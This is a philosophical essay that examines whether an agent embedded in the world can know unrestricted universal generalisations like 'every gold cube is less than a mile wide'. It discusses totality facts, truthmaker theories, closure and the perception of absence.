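# Whether an Embedded Agent Can Know Unrestricted Universal Generalisations

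## The question and the argument behind it

A universal generalisation is a statement of the form "every F is G". Some generalisations cover only a few objects, such as "every coin in my pocket is silver", which the speaker can check by looking at each coin and making sure the pocket is then empty. Others have no such limit. "Every gold cube is less than a mile wide" covers gold cubes everywhere and at all times, including any on planets that nobody will ever visit and any made a billion years from now. Few people would hesitate to assert it, but it is less clear whether anyone could know it, because it is about the whole world and a knower sees only a small part of that world.

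In the philosophy of science, the gold cube is a stock example of an accidental generalisation, which is a true universal generalisation that is not a law of nature and does not follow from one. Accidental generalisations can be robust. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific*, a man called Jones could have chosen another shirt this morning, and his choice would not have brought any enormous gold cube into existence. But the laws of nature allow a bigger cube, so nobody can derive the generalisation from the laws alone.

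### Instances and totality facts

To check the pocket, the speaker looks at the coins to establish the instances (this coin is silver, and so is that one), then feels the empty pocket to establish that there are no other coins in it. Without the second step, the speaker knows only about the coins on the table, which may not be every coin in the pocket. A totality fact is the fact that certain things are all the things of a kind, or all the things there are.

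If a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are Fs and each of them is G, it does not follow that every F is G, since there might be another F that is not. It does follow if we add the totality fact that every F is identical with one of a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The added statement is itself a universal generalisation, and for gold cubes it is as sweeping as the one it helps to establish. If there were no gold cubes, the original statement would still count as true by the usual conventions of logic, and its truth would rest on the totality fact alone.

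Refuting the generalisation is much easier. One gold cube two miles wide, anywhere, would refute it, and whoever found the cube would not need to know what else exists. The difficulty lies only in knowing that the generalisation is true, because "every gold cube is less than a mile wide" is equivalent to "no gold cube a mile wide or wider exists".

The gold-cube statement is also unrestricted, because it covers every gold cube at any place and time. In ordinary speech, context usually restricts what a generalisation covers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification*, a shopkeeper announces that everything is on sale, and the context limits "everything" to the goods in the shop. An embedded agent can often know restricted statements like this, for the same reason that the speaker can know about the coins.

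Logicians have a separate dispute, easily confused with this one, about whether anyone can generalise over absolutely everything at once. Michael Dummett held that concepts such as set and ordinal number are indefinitely extensible. By his definition, quoted in Florio's *Unrestricted Quantification* (2014), anyone who forms a definite conception of a totality of things falling under such a concept can use that totality to characterise a larger one. Take any supposed totality of sets, and consider the set of those members that do not contain themselves. By Russell's paradox this new set cannot belong to the totality, so the totality left something out. Dummett concluded that there is no domain of all sets, which leads to doubts about a domain of all objects. George Boolos concluded instead that some conditions determine no set. Timothy Williamson, in his essay "Everything" (2003), challenged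 the doubters to state their view at all, since "there is something over which we cannot quantify" seems to quantify over that very thing. The question remains open. Priest's *Absolute Generality*, a review of the 2006 collection of that name, lists six contributors in favour of quantifying over everything, five against and two undecided. The problem does not arise for gold cubes, because nobody can use a totality of gold cubes to characterise a further gold cube, and the set of all gold cubes is not itself a gold cube. The paradoxes give reason to think that sets and ordinals are missing from the domain, but no reason to think that donkeys or lumps of metal are. They therefore do not support extending to physical objects a worry Florio mentions, that if every domain leaves something out, even "no donkey talks" fails to exclude every counterexample. A domain of all physical objects, past,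 present and future, already contains anything that could be an exception to the statement about gold.

### The agent inside the world

An embedded agent is part of the world it represents, observes only some of that world, and acts in it. Every human being is an embedded agent. The term is used in artificial intelligence research, where *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) explains it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind can hold the whole game and every other game he might turn out to be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than the environment and made of the same kinds of parts, and no clean boundary separates her from the rest of it.

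An argument against knowledge of generalisations could start from Emmy's partial view of her world. Standing outside the world would not by itself give an agent a complete view, since Alexei also sees only what appears on the screen. But Alexei can go through all the possible games and rule out those that conflict with what he has seen, whereas Emmy, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of her world. This lack of storage matters less than one might expect for a generalisation about gold cubes, because an agent that inspected the cubes one by one would only need to record that it had found no exception so far. Emmy cannot inspect them all because she occupies a small region for a short time, and most of what the generalisation covers lies outside that region.

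A different argument could start from the fact that Emmy's own acts and beliefs are part of the world she is trying to describe. Demski and Garrabrant call her choice of action "just another fact about the environment". Jenann Ismael argues in *The Open Universe* that, in physics, any attempt to describe the universe as a whole involves self-reference, because the describer's actions are part of what happens. This can lead to what she calls interference, where an agent cannot settle a fact independently of representing it.

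Neither feature implies the other. An agent that could see everything that ever happens would still find its own acts among those events, and an agent whose acts made no difference to anything might still have only a partial view. The argument about gold cubes needs only the partial view. Nobody's opinion about mile-wide gold cubes creates or prevents one, at least in ordinary cases. Generalisations about what agents believe and decide are harder to separate from the agent who considers them.

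### Knowledge, certainty and probability

How much Emmy lacks depends on what knowledge requires. If it required certainty, meaning evidence that rules out every possibility of error, nobody would know that the coins in the pocket were silver either, since one of them might be a good plated fake. The conclusion about gold cubes would then follow without any appeal to totality facts.

High probability is arguably not enough for knowledge. A woman who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and a single winner can assign a probability of 0.999999 to its losing, but many epistemologists deny that she knows, before the draw, that it will lose. So showing that a generalisation is very probable does not yet show that anyone knows it. It also means that an argument that an agent cannot know a generalisation need not show that the agent should doubt it.

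The interesting case is inductive knowledge, which is knowledge of something that the agent's evidence supports but does not entail. In *Humean Disillusion*, which discusses how agents learn about laws and chances, Ismael (2023) deliberately uses "know" loosely. She requires only that knowledge fall short of certainty and involve the ability to learn from experience. A sceptical argument that succeeded against knowledge in this modest sense would be worth worrying about.

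### The argument

The argument below is a reconstruction. It draws on debates that philosophers mostly conduct separately, about what makes statements true, what knowledge requires, and induction. The example of the gold cube connects them.

1. The generalisation is true only in virtue of its instances together with a totality fact.
2. Knowing the generalisation requires access to that totality fact.
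3. Access to the totality fact requires either a survey of the whole world or evidence from the surveyed part that bears sufficiently on the rest.
4. An embedded agent cannot survey the whole world.
5. Evidence from the surveyed part does not bear sufficiently on the rest.

Therefore an embedded agent cannot know the generalisation.

In this argument, having access to a fact means observing it or having evidence for it that is good enough for knowledge. An agent might rely on a theory about how gold forms rather than a list of gold cubes, but its reasons for accepting the theory would still come from the part of the world that it and its informants have examined. The same is true of testimony, unless the witness has seen everything.

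The argument is valid. Suppose that the agent did know the generalisation. By (2) it would have access to the totality fact, and by (3) it would then have either a complete survey or sufficient evidence from a part. Premise (4) rules out the survey and premise (5) rules out the evidence, so the agent does not know the generalisation. This derivation does not use premise (1), which serves instead as a reason for (2). If the truth of the generalisation depends on there being no further gold cubes, it is natural to think that anyone who knows the generalisation must have some access to that fact. A critic who refutes (1) therefore removes a reason to accept (2) but does not show that (2) is false.

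Premise (1) also restricts the argument to generalisations that a further F could falsify. This excludes "Every gold cube has six faces", an unrestricted universal generalisation that people know without any survey. Having six faces is part of being a cube, so the generalisation would be true however many gold cubes there were, and its truth does not depend on a totality fact.

The weak spot in the wording is "sufficiently", which occurs in both (3) and (5) and must mean the same in both for the argument to be valid. If sufficient evidence is evidence that entails the totality fact, (5) is clearly true, since no facts about one region entail that another region contains no gold. But (3) then requires certainty, and anyone who believes in inductive knowledge will reject it. If sufficient evidence is whatever amount knowledge requires, (3) is hard to dispute, but (5) becomes a substantial claim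 that needs an argument. On a much stronger version of (5), evidence from the part gives no support to any claim about the rest. This version would make the generalisation unknowable on nearly any standard, and would also threaten the claim that it is highly probable.

### Where critics disagree

Premise (1) belongs to the theory of truthmaking, which studies what in the world makes a statement true. Some critics hold that a general statement can be true without any special fact to make it so. Others think that a law of nature can make it true, which fits the companion example of uranium spheres better than that of gold cubes. Accepting a totality fact does not settle the epistemic question. David Lewis and Gideon Rosen proposed that the world itself, taken as one concrete thing, makes claims of non-existence true. Ismael grants that this solves the truthmaker problem, but thinks it does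 not help an agent learn about the whole from a part.

Those who deny (2) need no view about truthmakers. They can point out that people know many things without access to what makes them true. A cook can know that the water is boiling without knowing about the molecular motion that boiling consists in. The defender of (2) has to explain why totality facts are different, and why knowing that every gold cube is small should involve knowing that some list of gold cubes is complete.

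Premise (3) attracts less opposition. The most likely objection is that an agent may assume there are no strange exceptions elsewhere unless something suggests otherwise, and that this assumption needs neither a survey nor evidence. Hardly anyone denies (4) for agents like us. How much (4) matters depends partly on cosmology, because a small world of known size would leave much less outside the survey. Ismael allows that each observation in such a world would bring an agent a little closer to knowledge of the whole.

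The argument depends most on (5). Anyone who thinks that good samples can give knowledge of what lies beyond them will deny it, and this includes most people who trust science. The best support for (5) comes from an argument of Ismael's, though she does not offer it as a reason for scepticism. She is arguing against Humeanism, the view that the world is at bottom a distribution of particular local facts, the Humean mosaic, with no necessary connections between its parts. On this view, the best summary of the whole mosaic determines what the laws and chances are. Ismael argues that if the mosaic is also indefinitely extendible, meaning that any finite stretch of it could continue further (a different idea from Dummett's), then an agent who observes one part learns nothing about the laws and chances. Since scientists evidently do learn about laws and chances, she rejects Humeanism.

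Barry Loewer and David Albert, who defend Humeanism, replied to Ismael in conversation that her problem is just the problem of induction, which everybody has. They said an agent should start with priors (the probabilities it assigns before the evidence comes in) that favour worlds where a large enough part resembles the whole. Both sides therefore think that agents in the actual world can learn about the whole from a part. Anyone who uses Ismael's reasoning to establish (5) has to accept the unconnected mosaic she rejects and also refuse the priors its defenders recommend.

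## What makes a universal generalisation true

According to premise (1), "every gold cube is less than a mile wide" is true only in virtue of its instances together with a totality fact. The dispute over this premise is easiest to follow if we imagine a world with very little gold.

### A world with three gold cubes

Suppose a world contains exactly three gold cubes, a, b and c, which are one, two and five centimetres wide. The generalisation that every gold cube is less than a mile wide is true there. A larger world could contain the same three cubes, unchanged, and a fourth, d, which is two miles wide. In that world a, b and c are still gold cubes less than a mile wide, but the generalisation is false. The three instances therefore do not entail it.

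A fuller description of the small world would not help if it described only what is there, because the larger world could also contain a duplicate of every star and grain of sand in the small one. Bricker (2013) makes the same point in *Truthmaking* about the statement that all humans weigh less than a ton. He argues that no thing necessarily rules out a supersized human existing elsewhere, relying on a Humean principle of recombination, which says roughly that anything can exist alongside anything else.

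Adding "a, b and c are all the gold cubes" restores the entailment, since any gold cube must then be one of the three small ones. The larger world is no longer a counterexample, because d makes the added statement false there.

But the addition is stronger than necessary. In a third possible world, where d is only ten centimetres wide, a, b and c are not all the gold cubes, but every gold cube is still less than a mile wide. The generalisation rules out large cubes but allows further small ones. A defender of premise (1) can reply that this third world has its own totality fact, about four cubes, which helps make the generalisation true there in the same way. So the truth of the generalisation does not depend on any particular list being complete, although it might still depend on there being some complete list.

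### Russell's general facts

In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Bertrand Russell (1918) argued that the world contains general facts as well as particular ones. By a "fact" he meant the kind of thing that makes a proposition true or false, as the state of the weather makes "it is raining" true. He imagined a chronicle of every particular fact in the universe, and argued that it would not completely describe the universe until its author added that these were all the particular facts there are. The added statement does not have to list itself, because it reports a general fact and the chronicle covers only particular ones.

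In *General Propositions and Existence* (1918), the fifth lecture of the same series, Russell applied the point to "complete induction", the supposedly safe method of proving that all men are mortal by going through the men one at a time. The method fails, he said, without the further premise "All men are among those I have enumerated", which is itself general. Russell had earlier held that the instances alone make a general statement true, but he now said that once each man has been found to be mortal, it is "definitely a new fact that all men are mortal". The totality claim has a similar role in the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*. According to a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*, every other truth can in theory be deduced from all the true atomic propositions (the simplest statements about particular things) "together with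 the fact that they are all".

The three-cube world shows that the logical part of Russell's argument is secure. His further conclusion, that the world contains an additional ingredient, is less secure because it assumes that whenever a true statement does not follow from others, something more must exist to make it true. Russell's definition of a fact comes close to including this assumption, and he admitted that he did not know the right analysis of general facts.

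### Armstrong's totality states of affairs

David Armstrong made the assumption explicit. He accepted the truthmaker principle, which says that every truth has a truthmaker, an entity whose existence necessitates that truth. The cubes a, b and c cannot be the truthmaker for the gold-cube generalisation, since they also exist in the world with the giant cube. In *A World of States of Affairs* (1997) and *Truth and Truthmakers* (2004), Armstrong proposed that the truthmaker is a totality state of affairs. A state of affairs, in his sense, is an entity such as the ball's being red, which exists only if the ball is red. In *General truths*, a chapter of the 2004 book, he quotes Russell's argument with approval and holds that totality states of affairs can be truthmakers for negative truths of every sort, among which he counts general truths.

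The central notion is totalling, a relation between a sum and a property. The sum of some things is the one object, possibly scattered, that they compose. As Bricker explains it, a sum totals a property if and only if nothing with that property lies even partly outside the sum. In the small world, the sum of a, b and c totals the property of being a gold cube. The truthmaker for the generalisation is then a conjunction of states of affairs: a's being a gold cube, a's being one centimetre wide, the corresponding states for b and c, and the sum's totalling the property. In the world with the giant cube, this conjunction does not exist because d is not part of the sum.

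Bricker points out that the account fails when some Fs consist of parts of other Fs. Suppose one world contains many scattered gold cubes, each an inch wide, and in another world the same cubes form a solid gold cube two miles wide. Each small cube is still a gold cube, and their sum still totals the property of being a gold cube, since the giant cube lies wholly within that sum. So the supposed truthmaker exists in a world where the generalisation is false. Bricker suggests that totalling should relate a class, rather than a sum, to the property. This solves the problem because the giant cube is not a member of the class of small cubes, but Armstrong would then have to explain what classes are and whether they are part of the concrete world.

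Jago (2014), in *The Cost of Truthmaker Maximalism*, raises the further problem of whether the totality fact has to count itself. Let s be the sum of all facts, so that s ought to total the property of being a fact. The fact that s totals this property would then be part of s. But s would also be part of that fact, because s is one of its constituents. Two different things cannot each be part of the other, so Jago concludes that there is no such fact and that totalling cannot work as Armstrong describes. Armstrong tries to avoid the problem by totalling only first-order facts, which do not include totality facts, and says that this leaves no truth without a truthmaker. Jago considers the restriction ad hoc. Whoever is right, the problem does not affect the totality of gold cubes, because a totality fact is not a gold cube.

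Even if the technical problems can be solved, one can still object that a totality fact is a suspicious thing to add to the world. Armstrong answered in his *Reply to Martin* (1997) that it is hardly an addition, because if space-time is the whole of being and is a vast conjunction of states of affairs, then the fact that these are all the states of affairs completes space-time. He also thought that anyone who accepts totality states of affairs needs no further negative ones.

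### Chalmers's "that's all" clause

A description can need a totality claim even if no entity corresponds to that claim. In *Constructing the World* (2012), David Chalmers asks how much information an ideal reasoner would need to work out every truth by reasoning alone. He models this reasoner on Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that could calculate the whole history of the universe from its state at one moment. Chalmers argues that a set of truths he calls PQTI is enough. P stands for the physical truths, Q for the truths about conscious experience, and I for the truths about who the reasoner is and what time it is now. T is the "that's all" clause, roughly that the world contains nothing beyond what P, Q and I require.

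Without T, the reasoner could work out everything about a, b and c and still be unable to rule out a world that also satisfies P, Q and I but contains something more, such as a nonphysical ghost or another region of space containing d. T covers gold cubes, ghosts and everything else in one clause, so the reasoner needs no separate totality claim for each kind of thing. T therefore resembles Armstrong's most inclusive totality state of affairs, but Chalmers can use T as a sentence without deciding what makes it true.

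Chalmers gives his reasoner T as part of the base. The reasoner does not derive T from the rest of the base, however well it reasons. An embedded agent has neither T nor the rest of the base, so it would have to get whatever it knows about totality in some other way.

### Truth without a counterexample

For most of his career David Lewis rejected totality facts along with the truthmaker principle. He thought that "there are no unicorns" is true because unicorns don't exist, and that nothing has to exist to make it true. He kept the weaker principle that truth supervenes on being. *Things qua truthmakers* (Lewis 2003) explains that worlds can differ in being in two ways, in whether something exists and in how something is. If two worlds differ in neither way, the same propositions are true in both.

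Lewis calls a thing a falsemaker for a proposition if the proposition is false in every world where the thing exists. If a unicorn could not have been anything else, a unicorn would be a falsemaker for "there are no unicorns", and the proposition is true because it has no falsemakers. The gold-cube case is less simple, because somebody could have melted d down and cast it as a sphere. But d, considered as having its actual shape and size essentially, is a falsemaker for the generalisation. Nothing of that kind exists in the small world, and on Lewis's view this is enough for the generalisation to be true there.

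Lewis also argued that the truthmaker principle asks for too much. If every truth in every world has a truthmaker there, then for any two worlds, each must contain something that the other lacks. Going from the small world to the larger one adds a cube, d, but Armstrong has to say that it also removes the totality state of affairs. It is unclear why adding a cube should require removing anything. Bricker doubts that this would persuade Armstrong, who counts states of affairs among the inhabitants of a world and so expects the loss. Still, the example shows that Armstrong posits the totality state of affairs so that the larger world will lack it, even though d's presence already distinguishes the two worlds.

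The usual reply to Lewis is that the truthmaker principle helps philosophers to "catch cheaters", meaning those who assert truths without accepting the existence of anything that would make them true. A phenomenalist, who believes only in sense experiences, may say that an unobserved ball is red because anyone who looked would have had an experience of red. Armstrong can ask what makes this conditional true. If Lewis exempts generalisations from needing truthmakers, it seems that the phenomenalist can ask for the same exemption. But the phenomenalist's conditionals also violate Lewis's principle, because two worlds could contain exactly the same experiences and differ over what an observer would have seen. The generalisation that there is no mile-wide gold cube satisfies the principle, because two worlds that are alike in everything they contain cannot differ over whether they contain such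 a cube.

Jago has a more ingenious reply. He supposes that Anna knows that Vulcans do not exist. This looks like a positive truth about Anna, and even moderate critics of Armstrong think such truths need truthmakers. But nobody can know something false, so whatever necessitates that Anna knows this also necessitates that there are no Vulcans. The critics would then have to accept an entity that excludes Vulcans. The argument has force against someone who divides all truths into positive ones that need truthmakers and negative ones that do not. It has less force against Lewis, who can say that Anna's knowledge depends partly on how things are with her and partly on the absence of Vulcans, with no single entity that guarantees both.

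### The world as truthmaker

Late in his life Lewis found a way to accept the truthmaker principle without totality facts. He and Gideon Rosen set it out in their *Postscript to 'things qua truthmakers'* (2003). Their approach relies on Lewis's counterpart theory, according to which a thing exists in another possible world if something there, its counterpart, resembles it closely enough in the relevant respects. The relevant respects depend on how we describe the thing. For example, we say that a lump of clay could have survived a squashing but a statue could not, even when the lump is the statue.

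Lewis had warned in the main paper against abusing this flexibility. One could describe his cat Long as "Long qua unaccompanied by unicorns" and stipulate that his counterparts exist only in worlds without unicorns. Long would then be a truthmaker for the truth that there are no unicorns. Lewis called this a cheap trick, because the similarity is unimportant and has nothing to do with what Long is like in himself.

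The whole world is a better candidate than a cat. Lewis and Rosen considered it, in Bricker's words, as "unaccompanied and intrinsically just as it is". Its counterparts under that description are whole worlds exactly like it. In the example of the three cubes, the small world under that description does not exist in the larger one, even if the larger one contains a perfect duplicate of it, because the duplicate is only part of a bigger world. The existence of the small world, so described, therefore guarantees that every gold cube is less than a mile wide.

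Jago objects that the trick still lets anything one likes serve as a truthmaker. If Elvis's counterparts are only those exact duplicates of him in worlds without Vulcans, they resemble him in every intrinsic respect and one extrinsic respect. The similarity is still predominantly intrinsic, as Lewis required, so Elvis makes it true that there are no Vulcans. Schwarz, in *Worlds qua truthmakers*, raises the related worry that a sufficiently strict name for our world satisfies the truthmaker principle too easily, and may show only that the demand for truthmakers was misguided. Bricker responds by fixing one counterpart relation for all questions about truthmaking, on which counterparts are always intrinsic duplicates and the counterparts of worlds are always worlds. If every duplicate of Elvis then counts as his counterpart, including those in worlds with Vulcans, Elvis no longer makes it true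 that there are no Vulcans. Bricker regards the exercise as "a metaphysical sideshow" and thinks Lewis's principle about being is the fundamental one.

Ross Cameron drops the shifting descriptions and holds that each world is essentially exactly as it is. Jago replies that one could as easily stipulate that the past is essentially as it is and has counterparts only in worlds just like ours, which would absurdly make the past a truthmaker for every negative truth. He also objects that the absence of Vulcans from Sydney should depend on Sydney, not on the whole world. This second objection has little force for the gold-cube statement, which is about everywhere. *The World and Truth About What is Not* (Saenz 2014) also argues that Cameron's appeal to the world fails, along with Jonathan Schaffer's version of it.

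Jago himself prefers negative facts. On his theory, the truthmaker would be the fact that the property of being a mile-wide gold cube lacks instances. This requires no list of the gold cubes and no further fact that the list is complete, but it does require a new way for things and properties to combine into facts, which Jago accepts as a drawback.

### Laws as truthmakers

Fred Dretske, Michael Tooley and Armstrong each developed a theory on which a law of nature is a relation between properties. If being F necessitates being G, then every F is G, however many Fs there are. On this theory some generalisations need no totality fact to make them true. For example, every sphere of enriched uranium is less than a mile wide, because the material would start a chain reaction and blow itself apart long before it reached that size. Adding another uranium sphere to the world could not falsify this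 generalisation unless the laws changed as well.

Lewis doubted that a relation between two properties could guarantee anything about the things that have them, and he said that calling the relation "necessitation" does not give it that power. Many laws also hold only when nothing interferes, so the generalisation depends on there being no interfering factors, which is another totality claim. On the best-system account, laws are summaries of the whole mosaic of particular facts, so whatever makes a law true already includes what happens everywhere.

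The theory of Dretske, Tooley and Armstrong does not explain what makes accidental generalisations true, and the generalisation about gold is accidental because the laws permit d. Armstrong himself needed totality states of affairs as well as laws to account for such generalisations.

### What is left of premise (1)

Only Armstrong's account supports the premise as it stands. If Lewis is right, no totality fact exists as a separate entity, and the instances, the three small cubes, do not make the generalisation true but merely fail to make it false. Lewis and Rosen replace the list with the world, and Jago replaces it with a negative fact. None of them denies that the truth of the gold-cube statement depends on the whole world. For any region smaller than the world, some possible world matches ours throughout that region but has a two-mile gold cube outside it, so nothing in the region settles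 whether the statement is true. The uranium generalisation may be an exception, if laws are relations between properties and hold throughout the world.

A defender of the sceptical argument can replace premise (1) with this weaker claim and avoid the dispute about truthmakers. But this makes premise (2) harder to motivate. Armstrong's totality fact is distinct from the generalisation, and it makes sense to ask whether a knower must have access to it. On Lewis's view, the knower can only be required to have access to the absence of mile-wide gold cubes, which is what the generalisation states. Requiring access to this absence only means requiring good enough evidence for the generalisation, and it does not yet follow that a knower needs a complete list of gold cubes.

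## Whether knowing a generalisation requires knowing that the list is complete

The best reason to think that a knower needs a complete list comes from Bertrand Russell's point that complete induction requires a general premise that the list is complete. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, he argued that anyone who inferred that premise would need another general premise. Since this has to end somewhere, people who have any general knowledge must have some that is primitive, meaning that they did not infer it from anything else.

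Russell thought that people rely on such general truths all the time. Someone who counts the people in a lecture room assumes that everyone there is in view, though some may be under the tables. A census taker assumes that a careful search has found everyone. Russell argued that nobody can check such an assumption by looking, because it is about what people do not see. Anyone who accepts it has to accept it "on its own evidence", and he admitted that many such assumptions have little to justify them.

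Russell thought that we seem to have general knowledge, and inferred that some of it must be primitive. A sceptic can reverse this inference and argue that nobody has primitive knowledge that a list of gold cubes is complete, so nobody knows that every gold cube is less than a mile wide.

### Deduction and induction

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell proves the logical half of this argument as a theorem. Hume's law is the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. She treats it as one of several barriers with the same structure, including the barrier between particular premises and universal conclusions. She and Greg Restall call the particular-universal barrier Russell's Law, after Bertrand Russell, in *Barriers to Implication*.

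Her proof uses models, artificial worlds that each consist of a set of objects and a specification of which objects have which properties. An extension of a model leaves the existing objects unchanged and may add new ones. She calls a sentence universal if it is true in some model but false in some extension of that model. "Every gold cube is small" (meaning less than a mile wide) is universal, because adding a large gold cube can make it false. "Cube a is small" is not, because adding objects doesn't change a. If no extension can make the premises false, then whenever they are true in a model, they are also true in all its extensions. So if the conclusion is false in one of those extensions, the premises do not entail it.

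The law needs the supposition about the conclusion because its simple form has exceptions. "It is raining" entails "either it is raining or every gold cube is small", and the longer sentence counts as universal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Barriers to Entailment* credits Gillian Russell with noticing that Russell's Law has the same type of exception that the logician Arthur Prior had used against Hume's law. Her theorem allows for these exceptions, since no new gold cube can falsify the longer sentence while it is raining. But the gold-cube generalisation still cannot be deduced from a list of small gold cubes, because a model in which the list is true can always be extended with a huge gold cube.

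The theorem is only about deduction. People who infer from many small gold cubes that all gold cubes are small do not think that their premises guarantee the conclusion. Bertrand Russell's conclusion about primitive knowledge follows only if all inferred knowledge comes from deduction, which believers in inductive knowledge deny.

A defender of his argument could reply that induction needs a general premise of its own, perhaps that unobserved things resemble observed ones. But following a rule of inference is different from using the rule as a premise. Someone who knows that it is raining, and that the street is wet if it is raining, can conclude that the street is wet without the further premise that inferences of this form are valid. If she needed that premise, she would need another to justify using it, and so on, and she would never reach the conclusion. An inductive reasoner can likewise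 say that she follows her rule without using it as a premise, though she still has to give some reason to think the rule is a good one. Even if she did need a general premise, it would be about resemblance, not about whether a list of gold cubes is complete.

Knowing that a list is complete is different from knowing a generalisation about the things on it, as an example from Bacon's *Inductive Knowledge* (2018) shows. An agent knows that there are exactly a thousand emeralds and which ones they are, perhaps because God has told her, but she has not yet seen their colours. Her list is complete, but she still cannot deduce from the first hundred being green that the other nine hundred are green. Bacon believes that observing enough green emeralds can put someone in a position to know that all of them are green, and he discusses several puzzles about how this is possible. Those puzzles arise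 even for an agent with a complete list, so an incomplete list cannot be their only source.

### Knowing a truth without knowing what makes it true

Premise (2) is plausible partly because it seems that a knower should have access to whatever makes a statement true. Bertrand Russell's lectures contain a counterexample to this general idea. He told his audience that they knew there were people in Timbuktu, though he doubted that any of his listeners could name one. The residents of Timbuktu make the statement true, but the audience had no evidence about any particular resident.

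The defender of premise (2) can answer that the residents had some influence on what the audience believed, because travellers had met them and written about them, whereas the absence of a giant gold cube has no such influence. This difference is real, but it would be a mistake to require that every known fact influence the knower. Someone who drops an ice cube into a hot pan knows that it will melt, even though the melting cannot have influenced her belief because it has not happened yet.

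Frank Ramsey's theory of knowledge does not require knowing that the list is complete. In a short note in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Ramsey (1931) counts a belief as knowledge if it is true, the believer is certain of it, and it arose in a reliable way. By certainty he seems to mean a settled state of mind rather than proof, since he remarks that people say "I know" whenever they are certain, without thinking about reliability. Something other than a belief must ultimately cause the belief, in a way that tends to produce true beliefs, but this cause does not have to be the fact that the belief is about. On this theory, whether someone knows that every gold cube is small depends on whether their way of forming such beliefs is reliable. The sceptic may say that it is not, but would have to argue for that separately, because premise (2) does not support it.

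### What follows about the unlisted cubes

As the three-cube world showed, the generalisation does not entail that any particular list is complete, and someone can know a generalisation without knowing how many instances it has. A jeweller whose only mould is two centimetres wide knows that every gold cube she casts in it is small, even if she has lost count of them. Premise (2) is false if it requires her to know that some list of the cubes is complete.

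However, the generalisation does entail something about cubes that are not on the list. Let L be a list of the gold cubes that an agent and her informants have examined, all of them small, and consider two statements:

- G: Every gold cube is less than a mile wide.
- H: Every gold cube that is not on L is less than a mile wide.

Let G be the generalisation that no gold cube is huge, and let H be the claim that no gold cube missing from the list L is huge. G entails H, because whatever is true of all gold cubes is true of the unlisted ones. H and the facts about the cubes on L together entail G. H rules out only huge unlisted cubes, whereas a totality fact (that L includes every gold cube) rules out unlisted cubes of any size.

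A sceptic can use H to repair the argument. This requires the closure principle, which is roughly that one knows what one competently deduces from what one knows. Pritchard (2022), in *In Defence of Closure*, gives what is now the standard version. Suppose that someone knows p, competently deduces q from it, and believes q because of this deduction. If she has not lost her knowledge of p along the way, she knows q. The condition about why she believes q is there because a person might know p and believe q for some unrelated bad reason. With closure, the argument becomes:

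1. If an agent knows G, she can come to know H by deducing it from G.
2. An embedded agent cannot come to know H.
3. Therefore an embedded agent does not know G.

The agent only needs to be able to know that there are no exceptions among the unexamined cubes. This requirement is much weaker than the one in the original premise (2), and it does not depend on truthmakers or complete lists.

Some philosophers would resist the new argument by rejecting closure. Fred Dretske rejected closure in 1970, using the example of a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal in the zebra enclosure. She seems to know that it is a zebra, and it follows that it is not a mule cleverly painted to look like one. But she could not tell a zebra from a painted mule, so it is odd to say that she knows it is not a painted mule. Dretske thought that her knowledge relies on background presuppositions that she cannot come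 to know by deducing them from what she knows. *The epistemic closure principle* (Luper 2012) includes another argument in its summary of the case against closure, which is that scepticism would be true if closure were, and scepticism is false.

But closure is unlikely to fail in the step from G to H. Dretske himself held that knowledge extends to many of its consequences, and H is the part of G that covers gold cubes not on the list, not a background presupposition of G in the way that the absence of painted mules is a presupposition of the visitor's belief. Someone who knew G but could not know H would know that all gold cubes are small without being able to know that the unexamined ones are, and it is hard to see what she would then know about any gold cubes beyond those on her list.

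Pritchard keeps closure and argues that the visitor does know the animal is not a painted mule. He distinguishes discriminating support, which lets someone tell two possibilities apart, from favouring support, which gives her reason to think one of them is much more likely. She cannot tell the animals apart by looking, but she knows that reputable zoos do not deceive their visitors, that the trick would be expensive, and that somebody would notice. Similarly, an agent who cannot inspect distant galaxies may have reasons to think they contain no giant gold cubes. Gold is scarce, and no known natural process would gather so much of it into a cube.

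How well this reply answers the sceptic depends on which possibility the sceptic raises. Pritchard offers it for local error-possibilities, which do not immediately call our background reasons into question. One giant gold cube in a universe otherwise like the part we have observed is a local possibility, and what we know about gold counts against it. But the sceptic may instead suggest that the rest of the universe is nothing like the observed part, which calls our background reasons about gold into question too, because they all come from the observed part.

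Pritchard separately considers global possibilities, such as being a disembodied brain that receives deceptive experiences. He prefers to regard our rejection of them as what Wittgenstein called a hinge commitment, which is not a candidate for knowledge and cannot take part in closure-based inferences. Someone could treat the assumption that the universe is broadly alike throughout as another hinge. It would then have much the same role as Bertrand Russell's assumption about the census, although Russell's argument requires some general assumptions to be knowledge. A sceptic who refuses the assumption is relying on premise (5), that evidence from the surveyed part does not bear sufficiently on the rest, and this premise is the only support for the second step of the new argument.

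### Searching a pocket

Premise (2) applies to restricted generalisations as well. "Every coin in my pocket is silver" is true only if the pocket contains no copper coin that the speaker has missed. If nobody could know that something is absent, nobody could know even this generalisation about the coins, which is implausible. A defender of the sceptical argument therefore has to allow that people can learn by a local search that something is absent.

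Most philosophers agree that people can see that something is missing, but they disagree about whether people literally perceive the absence or only come to believe in it because of what they perceive. Anna Farennikova argues for literal perception in *Seeing Absences*. When someone looks for her laptop and doesn't find it, she holds an image of it in visual working memory that fails to match what she sees on the table. On Farennikova's theory, seeing that the laptop is absent consists in this mismatch. In *Perception of Absence and Penetration from Expectation*, Farennikova adds that expectations indirectly affect such experiences. *Perceptual Experiences of (Depicted) Absence* defends a more moderate view on which we perceive absences and expectations weakly influence how the experience feels.

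The speaker checks the pocket by touch, which may work differently. In *Touching Voids*, Cavedon-Taylor discusses a patient who feels the gap left by an extracted tooth. He argues that the case is a problem both for the mismatch theory and for a rival theory that explains experiences of absence by metacognition, the mind's monitoring of its own activity. He suggests that the patient's experience depends on a body schema, a representation of the body that still includes the tooth. This would not explain how people feel that a pocket is empty, since coins are not parts of the body.

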